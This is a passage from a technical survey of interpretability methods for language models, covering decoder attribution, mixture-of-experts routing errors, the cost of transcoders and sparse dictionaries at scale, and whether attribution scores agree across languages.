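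All three results can be correct. "Le chien est" helps the model predict that an adjective comes next, and "black" determines which adjective. The mistake is to use the first result to explain why the model chose that particular adjective, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model includes a false statement in its summary of a document, and an attribution tool gives most of the credit to the words the model had just written. This doesn't show that the document had nothing to do with the error. To check the document's role, the user would have to keep the summary so far fixed and divide the credit only among the words of the document.

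### Integrated Gradients and the model's own words

Nguyen measured how much this matters with Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method. A plain gradient can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 4 the gradient is 0, so the input seems irrelevant, although it accounts for the entire output.

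Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline b that contains no information, such as a vector of zeros, and averaging the gradient on the way to the real input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way from 0 to 4 and 0 after that. The average is 0.25, and multiplying by the distance of 4 gives a score of 1. For smooth functions, the scores always add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness:

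A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = f(x) − f(b)

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps.

Nguyen applied this to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open decoder, using 120 English questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. In the local next-token setting, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the attribution on average, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens. Much of that went to the marker that opens the text, which tends to absorb attention without carrying content. A user who looked only at the largest scores would see a lot of punctuation and words the model had already generated. Each token in these short answers had at most 15 generated tokens before it, so the model's own words may well receive a larger share in longer answers.

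Keeping the earlier words fixed removes them from the list and also changes the ranking of the prompt words; the rank correlation between the two settings is only 0.63. The ranking changes because the partial answer is present from the start instead of being scaled up from zero along with the question, which alters the gradients along the path from baseline to input.

An attribution method can rank the prompt tokens differently depending on whether it explains a word's probability or the logarithm of that probability. The two scores always rise and fall together, but their rankings had a correlation of just 0.47. Few users of an attribution tool would think to check which score it explains.

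### What happens when the model changes its route

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many parameters while using only some of them at a time.

As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch to other experts. The output then jumps, but the gradients along the path don't include the jump. In an invented example, where α is the fraction of the path covered, the output is 2α for the first half and 2α + 3 for the second, because the router switches experts at the midpoint. The gradient is 2 on both halves, so the method assigns a total credit of 2, although the output rises from 0 to 5. The missing 3, or 60 per cent of the change, comes from the switch, and taking smaller steps won't recover it.

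Nguyen found errors of this size in practice. Over 60 questions, the scores failed to account for a median of 56 per cent of the change with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because a coarse sum can overshoot. When Nguyen fixed the experts at every step to those the router chose for the real input, the median fell steadily, from 37 per cent with 50 steps to 17 per cent with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models gave broadly similar results.

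Freezing the route reduces the error, but the scores then show only how much each word mattered given the chosen experts. They give a word no credit for causing the router to choose those experts. This could be a serious omission in a multilingual model. If the router sends Tamil and English tokens to different experts, that choice is part of how the model distinguishes the two languages. Nguyen did not test this.

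The scores were still useful when they did not add up as completeness requires. For 91 per cent of the generated tokens in the local next-token setting, removing the top-ranked tokens damaged the prediction more than removing tokens in random order. The size of a token's completeness error was only weakly related to how well its ranking did on this test. Completeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is faithful, and one should test the ranking directly.

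This also makes it harder to interpret the film-review test, where Integrated Gradients did no better than random choice even on the trained classifier. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, which may have been too few.

### Tracing influence through the earlier sentences

Discarding the credit given to the model's own words works less well when those words contain the reasoning. Suppose a prompt says "Tom has three boxes of four apples. He eats two. How many are left?" The model writes "Three times four is twelve. Twelve minus two leaves ten." Its second sentence draws directly on "He eats two" and on the "twelve" in its first. If we discard the credit given to generated text, the boxes hardly seem to matter.

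Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, show that most existing methods do discard it. Their alternative, called CAGE, passes the credit on. (Their attribution graphs connect pieces of text, and have little to do with the graphs of dictionary features that Ameisen and colleagues build.)

CAGE first runs an ordinary attribution method for each generated sentence and records how much credit each earlier sentence gets, including generated ones. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. If we leave out the question, the result for Tom's apples might look like this.

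| Generated sentence | Credit to "three boxes of four apples" | Credit to "He eats two" | Credit to "Three times four is twelve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times four is twelve | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Twelve minus two leaves ten | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last sentence owes 0.6 of its credit to the sentence about twelve, which in turn owes 0.9 of its own to the boxes. The boxes therefore get 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and "He eats two" gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Without this step, the boxes would have had a quarter of the credit given to the prompt. For longer answers, let A be the table of direct credit, with a row and a column for every sentence. The total credit is

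A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² covers influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ covers two, and I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed prompt sentences from the most to the least important and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE outperformed the version without propagation in every comparison, by an average of 11 per cent on finding facts in a text and 16 per cent on arithmetic problems.

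For the arithmetic problems, they also inserted irrelevant sentences and checked whether each relevant sentence received roughly its fair share of credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. Even the best combination gave a fair share to only 64 per cent of the relevant sentences. This second test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need, and used them about equally.

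The deletion results are impressively consistent, but many of the gains are small. The tests also replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens, which may be as unusual an input for a decoder as mask markers are. CAGE makes assumptions that Walker and Ewetz defend as simplifications. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Because each row has to add up to 1, all the credit goes to the prompt, even when the model relied on a fact it had learned in training. CAGE would therefore be a poor tool for finding out whether a false statement came from the document or from the model's training.

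*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea in FlashTrace, which traces the credit absorbed by intermediate generated tokens back through a limited number of steps. Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address a different weakness, which is that most attribution methods use linear approximations. Their method also measures how the gradient itself changes and how much information is lost when a token is hidden, and they report better faithfulness than existing methods on several decoders.

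### Adapting the methods or changing the question

Walker and Ewetz give the basic reason to think that encoder methods carry over. Each step of generation is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain one step. The explanations of individual steps must then be combined, and CAGE is a workable way to do this. Probes needed even less adaptation, since Li and colleagues used logistic regression on decoders much as others had used it on mBERT.

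Nguyen thinks the change is more fundamental, because a classifier's user never had to decide whether the output counts as part of the input. Two attribution tools can give different rankings for the same answer and both be right. Comparing them on a single faithfulness test would then be a mistake, because the test should vary only what the contract makes eligible and measure the score the contract specifies. It also matters whether the tester recalculates the original answer's probability or lets the model write a new answer, because the two methods measure different things.

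The evidence favours a position between these two. The calculations work on generated text with moderate changes, and Nguyen's own deletion results show that a classic method can still rank tokens usefully. But researchers still have to choose what to explain, and the rankings depend on that choice far more than users of these tools are likely to expect.

The probing and steering studies covered several languages, up to 16 for Li and colleagues, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, Nguyen, and Walker and Ewetz all ran their attribution tests on English datasets. The French sentence about the dog is only an illustration. The figures of 29 and 25 per cent could be quite different in Telugu, where the question and the answer take more tokens while an English system prompt stays the same length. CAGE reduces this problem by working with whole sentences, but Thai doesn't normally mark the end of a sentence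 with punctuation, so even dividing the text into sentences would need some care.

How well an attribution method built for encoders can explain why a model classified a Tamil speaker's complaint as spam depends on what the model wrote. If it answered with the single word "spam", the method can be used almost unchanged, provided it removes words in a way the model can handle. If it wrote three paragraphs explaining the company's policy and rejected her complaint at the end, she would first have to choose which sentence she wants explained and whether to count the model's own earlier sentences as reasons. A tool that makes these choices for her should at least show her what they were.

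## Whether the methods work on very large models

Most of the experiments described so far used models far smaller than the largest ones in use. The table gives the largest model in some of the main multilingual studies.

| Study | Main method | Parameters of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Harrasse and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoders | 1 billion |
| *Language Defaults Before Content* | Activation patching | 9 billion |
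| Andrylie and colleagues | Dictionary features | 9 billion |
| Holmström and colleagues | Scores for sharing | 14 billion |
| Srivastav | Steering | 27 billion |
| Tang and colleagues | Switching off neurons | 70 billion |
| Wendler and colleagues | Logit lens | 70 billion |
| Schut and colleagues | Logit lens | 141 billion |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Attribution graphs | Not published (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

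By comparison, the open model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has about a trillion, although both use only a small part of their parameters for each token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

The studies that included models with 70 billion parameters used methods that need little compute. The logit lens, for example, needs one run of the model and one extra matrix multiplication per layer. The open studies that used dictionary features covered models with at most 9 billion parameters. The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's own researchers studied.

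Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that study. An outsider can send text to a closed model and read the answer, and some services also return the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Probes, patching, gradients and dictionaries all require access to the internal states, so outsiders cannot use them. Deleting text still works, but it can take many requests. To find out which of the 20 sentences in a complaint led to the verdict "spam", one could delete each sentence in turn, run every version 20 times and count the verdicts. With 20 runs of the full text for comparison, that takes 420 requests for one complaint.

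### Where the cost grows

Size is a particular problem for the cross-layer transcoders behind attribution graphs. A feature in the first layer can contribute to the output of every layer, so it needs a separate direction for each. A feature in the second layer needs one direction fewer, and so on. The directions alone therefore require

parameters = layers × (layers + 1) / 2 × features per layer × width

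where width is the length of the residual-stream vector. Here is the count for two illustrative models.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 80 |
| Layers × (layers + 1) / 2 | 78 | 3,240 |
| Features per layer | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Width | 768 | 8,192 |
| Parameters in the transcoder | 0.6 billion | 2.7 trillion |

The large model has the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the transcoder would be almost 40 times as big as the model it explains. The roughly 4,400-fold increase is the product of a factor of 42 from the extra layers, 11 from the greater width and 10 from the extra features. The last factor is a guess, since nobody knows how many features a large model needs. Separate single-layer dictionaries with the same number of features would need about 66 billion parameters for their directions, a fortieth as many as the transcoder.

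*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reduced the computation for cross-layer transcoders by skipping inactive features, which are the majority at any moment. The computation then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so Google had to split them across many devices. It released cross-layer transcoders only for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it released single-layer dictionaries for every layer, plus one dictionary per model that spans four layers. Researchers can also build attribution graphs from single-layer transcoders, but in a comparison on the 1-billion-parameter model, these graphs needed more features to account for the same share of the influence on the output, which makes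 them harder to read.

A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how large its cross-layer transcoder would need to be. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists the same width of 2,048 for Qwen3-1.7B and for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With the same number of features per layer, a transcoder for the larger model would have only about three times as many parameters, because the model has 48 layers instead of 28. But a mixture-of-experts model may represent more concepts in vectors of the same length. The Qwen Team trained dictionaries with up to 128,000 features per layer for its two mixture-of-experts models, compared with 32,000 for Qwen3-1.7B.

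### Cheaper ways to find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of components that together produce some behaviour, and finding one may not require a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built circuits from the model's own neurons, taken inside the feed-forward block before its last matrix mixes them. These circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the block's output, which earlier attempts had mostly used. They also used an attribution method that needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for their version of Integrated Gradients.

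They tested this on English verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

share preserved = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons)

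If the full model prefers "have" to "has" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and a model with every neuron set to its average value by 0, the circuit's share of the preference is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a share close to 1, and removing only those neurons almost eliminated the preference. These circuits did as well as circuits of dictionary features from Llama Scope, an open set of dictionaries for the same model. Llama Scope may be a weak baseline, for reasons given below, but Arora and colleagues report similar results with Gemma 2 and its dictionaries.

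The sentences followed fixed English templates. Gidi and colleagues have already studied verb agreement in 29 languages, so those languages would be a natural place to try the neuron method. The main objection is that a circuit of 200 neurons is hard to describe in words, since few neurons stand for a single concept.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, keep the dictionary features and make the search cheaper. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each text and records which features are active. It then predicts the features at a later point Zⱼ from those at an earlier point Zᵢ, choosing the matrix of connections A that minimises

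‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A)

The second term sets weak connections to zero. On a benchmark of 16 artificial tasks and one real task, CircuitLasso recovered the known circuits about as accurately as methods that intervene on the model, and took much less time.

The largest model Yin and colleagues used has 9 billion parameters. CircuitLasso has its own scaling problem, because with 100,000 features at each point, A has 10 billion possible entries for every pair of points. CircuitLasso also finds correlations, so it could connect features that don't affect each other. On multilingual text, for example, an early feature for Tamil script and a late feature for writing Tamil words would be active on the same texts. A researcher could use CircuitLasso to find candidates with little compute, then patch the few that matter.

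### The open dictionaries and their languages

By 2026, researchers who could not afford to train their own dictionaries could choose from several free sets. The fidelity figures in the table come from *Language Defaults Before Content*, which measured them at the last token of multilingual prompts, using one model from each family.

| Dictionaries | Models | Training text | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
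| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, mostly English | 0.26–0.55 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | Qwen's own pretraining text | 0.45–0.73 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Five Gemma 3 models, 0.27 to 27 billion | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining text | 0.90–0.96 |

Fidelity here means

1 − (length of the reconstruction error / length of the original state)

At a score of 0.5, the error is half as long as the state itself, so a Llama Scope feature list omits much of what the model computed. Gemma's scores are much higher, but a high score can be misleading. In the earlier example of anisotropy, a dictionary that returned only the constant part, (0, 0, 20), for every word would score 0.89 on the word (1, 2, 20) while losing everything that distinguishes that word from others. McDougall and colleagues use a better measure, which compares the dictionary's error with the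 error from always guessing the average state.

The way Google trained Gemma Scope 2 may also make it less suitable for studying languages. McDougall and colleagues penalised very frequently active features, and found that this could eliminate all features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. A feature that marks text as English would probably exceed that limit, while one for Tamil would not. This could be one reason Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce Gemma's switch to English with dictionary features, though nobody has tested it.

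Outsiders cannot check how much Tamil or Amharic text the Gemma and Qwen dictionaries were trained on, because the training text is proprietary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides reproducible dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but these were trained on FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus.

In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the language of their training text. They trained one dictionary in each pair on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Maltese and Tibetan. They then used the features to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B into other languages during translation and summarisation. On Gemma, the multilingual dictionaries did better on every measure of language choice and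 quality. On Llama, the gains were smaller, and multilingual training did not clearly improve the choice of language.

Llama Scope hardly worked at all for steering. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute this partly to its English-heavy text and partly to its design. They built one vector per language from the dictionary features and calculated how much of the variation among these vectors a single shared direction explains. Separability is the rest:

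separability = 1 − (largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / sum of all its eigenvalues)

For two languages whose vectors have a correlation of r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so separability is (1 − r)/2. A correlation of 0 gives 0.5, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.05. Llama Scope's separability was lower than that of the model's raw states at every layer. The dictionary therefore made the languages look more alike than they are in the model, and a researcher relying on it could easily overestimate how much Llama shares between them.

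Each balanced dictionary for models of this size took only about three hours to train on a single H100 graphics processor, using about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million per language. That is probably enough data for features that mark a language, since they are active all the time. It may be far too little for a feature that stands for a specific concept in one language, such as refunds in Maltese. None of these studies counted how many such concepts a dictionary captures in each language.

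### Labels and features in languages the labeller reads badly

If the large model in the cost example had 100,000 features in each of its 80 layers, there would be 8 million features to describe. Language models now write most of these descriptions. In Andrylie and colleagues' procedure, one model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature. A second model sees only the description and predicts which new texts activate the feature. For the language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, the median accuracy was about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Averaged over 15 languages, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.64, so the second model missed about a third of the texts that activated the features.

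A description can also pass this test but omit the main point. Andrylie and colleagues print the descriptions of two features they selected for being specific to English. One mentions conversational fragments and the other formal or factual writing, but neither mentions English. If the labelling model sees only English examples, nothing in them indicates that the language matters. Adding texts in other languages that do not activate the feature might fix this. An average over 15 languages also does not show how much worse the labels are in languages the labelling model reads badly.

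One alternative is to label features in English and reuse them elsewhere, and the Qwen Team measured how well this works for toxic text in 13 languages. For each feature they calculated

(share of toxic texts that activate it) − (share of harmless texts that activate it)

and kept up to ten features with the largest difference. A new text counted as toxic if any of these features was active anywhere in it. In English, this simple rule reached an F1 score above 0.90. (F1 combines precision and recall, and calling every text toxic would have scored 0.67.) The English features also worked well in Russian and French. They did worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

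The Amharic result could be due to the dictionary, the model's poor knowledge of Amharic, or different ideas of toxicity among the annotators. Finding features again in each language needs little data. *Qwen-Scope* reports that a tenth of the examples is enough to keep about 99 per cent of the original performance, on average across the languages. A few hundred labelled Amharic texts are much easier to obtain than a new dictionary.

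*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labelling in another way, by training one dictionary for four models from different companies. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate dictionaries did, and models added later could reuse the existing descriptions. If this worked for large models, researchers could label features once on small ones. But the four models have only about a billion parameters each, and a concept found only in a large model would be missing from the shared dictionary.

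### Doubts about the features themselves

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes on a model's raw states detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from dictionary features, and said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Arora and colleagues also note that methods trained for one task often outperform dictionaries.

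The usual reply is that a probe can find only what its builder already had in mind, while a dictionary can reveal something unexpected. Google has not abandoned dictionaries either. Google DeepMind (2025) presents Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for studying jailbreaks and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. McDougall and colleagues are now more interested in such uses than in new designs, and they list comparisons with simple baselines among the open problems. The toxicity result alone does not answer the objection, but it would if an ordinary probe trained on the same few hundred examples did worse.

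More basically, a feature may not activate reliably when its concept is present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share that activated it. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 most interpretable features they tested were activated by half or fewer of the new texts. This is only 6 per cent, but the test had already excluded rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These two filters removed 51 per cent of features in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 79 per cent in those with a million. They would probably also remove a feature for a concept in a low-resource language. Among the remaining features, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries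 got wider in all seven designs tested.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a different cause in dictionaries that keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token, as Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope do. Suppose k is 3 and the scores are 5, 3, 2.01 and 2.00. The third feature is active and the fourth is not, but slightly rewording the sentence could reverse them. In dictionaries for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase from 0.65 to 0.50, while making the dictionary four times wider had almost no effect. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would have given the least reliable setting. Training the dictionary to keep active features ranked above inactive features with similar scores raised the survival rate by 8.8 percentage points.

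Huang and colleagues tested paraphrases in one language. A translation changes every token, so the effect could well be larger. If a feature is active on an English complaint but inactive on its Tamil translation, the model may lack the concept in Tamil, or the feature may have scored just below the cut-off. Checking the score would often settle which, and patching the underlying state avoids using the dictionary.

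Two dictionaries trained separately on the same data can also contain different features, and Ognev and colleagues cite evidence that most of the features differ. Researchers should be wary of any claim about languages that depends on one dictionary, especially a claim that a feature is missing.

### What researchers have compared across sizes

A few multilingual results do cover more than one size of model.

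| Result | Models compared | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features common to two languages | A small Anthropic model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | More than doubled |
| English toxicity features applied to other languages | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | Worked better |
| English words in the middle layers | Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Same pattern |
| Failures that arise when the model translates its answer | Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion | Lower share, still high |

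The first two suggest that larger models share more between languages. But in the Qwen comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model's dictionary also had twice as many features, which could explain some of the improvement. The Llama 2 result is the best reason to think that English words would remain readable in larger models trained mostly on English.

Any claim about models with hundreds of billions of parameters is extrapolation. This applies to Qian and Scherrer's finding that an English default precedes the content, and they call for tests on larger and instruction-tuned models. It also applies to the hope that larger models share more across languages. A larger network has room for separate machinery for each language, so the pressure to share could weaken at some point. A good test would adapt Harrasse and colleagues' design by training models of five or six sizes on the same text. Even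 if the largest had only a few billion parameters, the results would show whether sharing is still rising with size or has begun to level off.

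## Whether input attributions agree across languages

Checking whether explanations agree across languages takes far less computing power than building dictionaries for large models. Input attribution is the easiest type of explanation to check because it gives every token a number that researchers can compare directly. Deciding what agreement or disagreement means is harder.

### The test, step by step

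Suppose a model classifies an English hotel review as negative, and a researcher wants to know whether it relies on the same words in Spanish. The researcher would:

1. Translate the review and check that its meaning has not changed.
2. Run the model on both versions and check that it gives the same answer. Otherwise the two explanations concern different decisions.
3. Apply one attribution method to both versions, explaining the same number in each, such as the probability of "negative".
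4. Add up the scores of the tokens within each word.
5. Match each English word to its Spanish counterparts, usually with an alignment program.
6. Calculate how closely the two sets of word scores correlate.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, introduced this way of comparing scores through word alignment. When several words correspond to one English word, they add up the scores. The German for "8pm" is "20 Uhr", so the German score for "8pm" is the score of "20" plus the score of "Uhr". They then use the Spearman rank correlation. If no two words are tied, it is

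ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's ranks in the two languages.

Alignment itself causes some errors. If an English word with no counterpart gets a score of 0, "the" automatically looks unimportant in Russian, which has no articles. Matching words by spelling is less accurate for languages with many word forms. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) matched words in written rationales to the input this way, found fewer matches in Arabic and Bengali, and treated its agreement scores for those languages as lower bounds.

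### How token splitting changes the result

mBERT's tokenizer splits "desagradable", Spanish for "unpleasant", into "desa", "grada" and "ble". This example comes from *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024), but the scores below are invented.

| English word | Score | Spanish word | Token scores | Sum | Average |
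|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | La | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| room | 0.20 | habitación | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| was | 0.10 | era | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| unpleasant | 0.65 | desagradable | 0.21, 0.18, 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If we add up the token scores, the words have the same order in both languages and the correlation is 1. If we average them, "habitación" moves ahead of "desagradable". These two words are then each one rank out of place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation falls to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

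Adding up the scores of a word's pieces can favor words that are split into more pieces. Suppose the tokenizer also splits "habitación" into four pieces, and each gets 0.16. The word's total is now 0.64, which is higher than the total for "desagradable", and the correlation is 0.8 again. Many attribution methods never produce negative scores, so each extra piece can only raise a word's total. Methods that produce negative scores avoid this, but the scores of an important word's pieces can then cancel out.

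Token splitting also affects erasure tests. A test that keeps only the top-scoring token would keep "unpleasant" in English and "habitación" in Spanish. The Spanish explanation would fail the test, although its word scores are nearly the same as the English ones.

### Agreement as a test of faithfulness

To evaluate attribution methods, Zaman and Belinkov used agreement between languages as evidence that a method is faithful. They took the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg, who describe the common assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that have similar outputs. A translation is a similar input and, unlike a sentence with words deleted, it is natural text.

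They trained mBERT and XLM-R on English examples of natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then explained the models' predictions for the same sentence pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. The table gives the average correlation between the English explanations and those in the other four languages when the method explains the top prediction.

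| Attribution method | How it combines the entries of a token's vector | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | Length (L2) | 0.72 |
| Activation | Length (L2) | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | Length (L2) | 0.61 |
| Shapley sampling | Not needed | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mean | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | Not needed | 0.15 |
| Input × gradient | Mean | 0.06 |
| LIME | Not needed | 0.04 |

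Gradient methods score every entry of a token's vector, and researchers must combine these scores into one per token. If a vector had two entries with scores of 3 and −3, their mean would be 0, but their length, the square root of 9 + 9, would be about 4.2. The choice between mean and length alone moves input × gradient from near the bottom of the table to the top.

LIME may have scored low because Zaman and Belinkov ran it with only 50 randomly chosen altered copies of each input. With so few copies, even two runs on the same English sentence might not have agreed very well. A comparison between languages needs this same-sentence agreement as a baseline, at least for methods that involve chance.

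The activation result is a serious problem for the whole approach, because it shows that two explanations can agree closely while neither reflects how the model reached its decision. In this study, "activation" means the values in the model's embedding layer, which holds the vectors that tokens have before the first layer processes them. A word's score is the length of its input vector, which would be the same if the model had chosen the opposite label. Yet this method has the second-highest agreement, well ahead of Integrated Gradients. This may be because vector length depends on things that a word and its translation have in common, such as how frequent they are.

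Zaman and Belinkov checked their procedure by aligning the words at random. The correlations fell almost to zero, so the agreement depends on matching the right words. They also found that multilingual models represent a batch of sentences as more similar to its translation than to random batches. But neither check can detect a method that scores words by something unrelated to the decision if it does so in both languages.

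They also point out that their test separates methods much better than comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Scores on their test had a standard deviation of 0.25 across methods, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 on the erasure tests. They attribute the difference to noise from the unnatural inputs that erasure creates, which may be right. But a wide spread doesn't show that a test measures faithfulness, and a method that ignores the prediction scores near the top on theirs.

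The results by language are also hard to interpret. Averaged over all methods, the correlation with English was 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages, but 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. Agreement tended to be higher in languages in which the models were more accurate (a correlation of 0.83 over the seven languages). Zaman and Belinkov conclude that explanations are less faithful in poorly represented languages. However, they do not mention removing sentence pairs for which the model's answer differed between the two languages. Averaged over the two models, accuracy was 83 per cent in English and 58 per cent in Swahili, so at least 24 per cent of the pairs must have received different answers. Thai had the lowest agreement even though the models were more accurate in Thai than in Swahili. Thai is written without spaces between words, so errors in dividing the text into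 words and aligning them may be part of the reason.

### Multilingual models against monolingual ones

Zhao and Aletras asked whether attribution is less faithful for a multilingual encoder than for a monolingual one, rather than comparing explanations between languages. They ran erasure tests in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They compared mBERT with a BERT model for each language, and XLM-R with a RoBERTa model for each, on three tasks per language and with five attribution methods. They divided every score by the score of random attributions, so 1 means no better than chance.

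Explanations were mostly more faithful for mBERT than for the monolingual BERT models, but less faithful for XLM-R than for the monolingual RoBERTa models. The largest gap was in French, where comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 for RoBERTa and 1.06 for XLM-R. Zhao and Aletras also used "soft" versions of the tests, which weaken every token according to its score instead of keeping or removing it entirely. The differences nearly vanished on these versions, where the largest was 0.05.

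They suspected that tokenizers caused the multilingual models' lower faithfulness. XLM-R splits 26 per cent of English words in their data, while RoBERTa splits only 8 per cent. Across three languages and two pairs of model types, a larger difference in splitting went with lower faithfulness for the multilingual model (correlations of −0.79 to −0.91). But there are only six data points, in two groups, one for each type of model, so any other difference between the two types could produce the same correlation.

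In a more convincing experiment, Zhao and Aletras replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with that of the French RoBERTa. They built vectors for the new tokens from the old ones and kept the network's other weights.

| French model | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| XLM-R with RoBERTa's tokenizer | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| XLM-R | 1.09 | 1.07 |

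The new tokenizer closed about three fifths of the gap, so a multilingual encoder's low score can depend more on how the tokenizer divides words than on how the model processes the language. Zhao and Aletras also found a larger gap in sufficiency for a bigger version of XLM-R. They conclude that attribution is less faithful for larger multilingual models, but their evidence comes from one family of encoders, and the gap in comprehensiveness hardly changed.

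### ICE: comparing explanations with random words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) extended this kind of testing to seven decoder models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike the usual erasure tests, its method, Intervention-Consistent Explanation, compares each explanation with random token sets of the same size and removes text in more than one way.

An attribution method first picks the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores. The researchers keep these, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

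score retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with the full text − score with empty input)

The empty input still contains the instructions, so subtracting its score corrects for any preference the model has for one label. Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 on the full text, 0.50 on an empty input, and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are left. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

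To judge whether 0.79 is good, Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. If it beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92 per cent. For a single sentence, this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the p-value is (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10. They therefore use up to 500 examples per dataset. They call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60 per cent and anti-faithful if it is below 50 per cent, which means that random tokens usually do better.

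Deleting the remaining tokens leaves "gorgeous seductive". Infill instead replaces them with tokens from other examples, which might give "gorgeous a seductive an". This keeps the text at its original length, and a filter excludes tokens that would reveal a label. In the illustration, infill lowers retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 per cent, even though the explanation and the prediction are the same.

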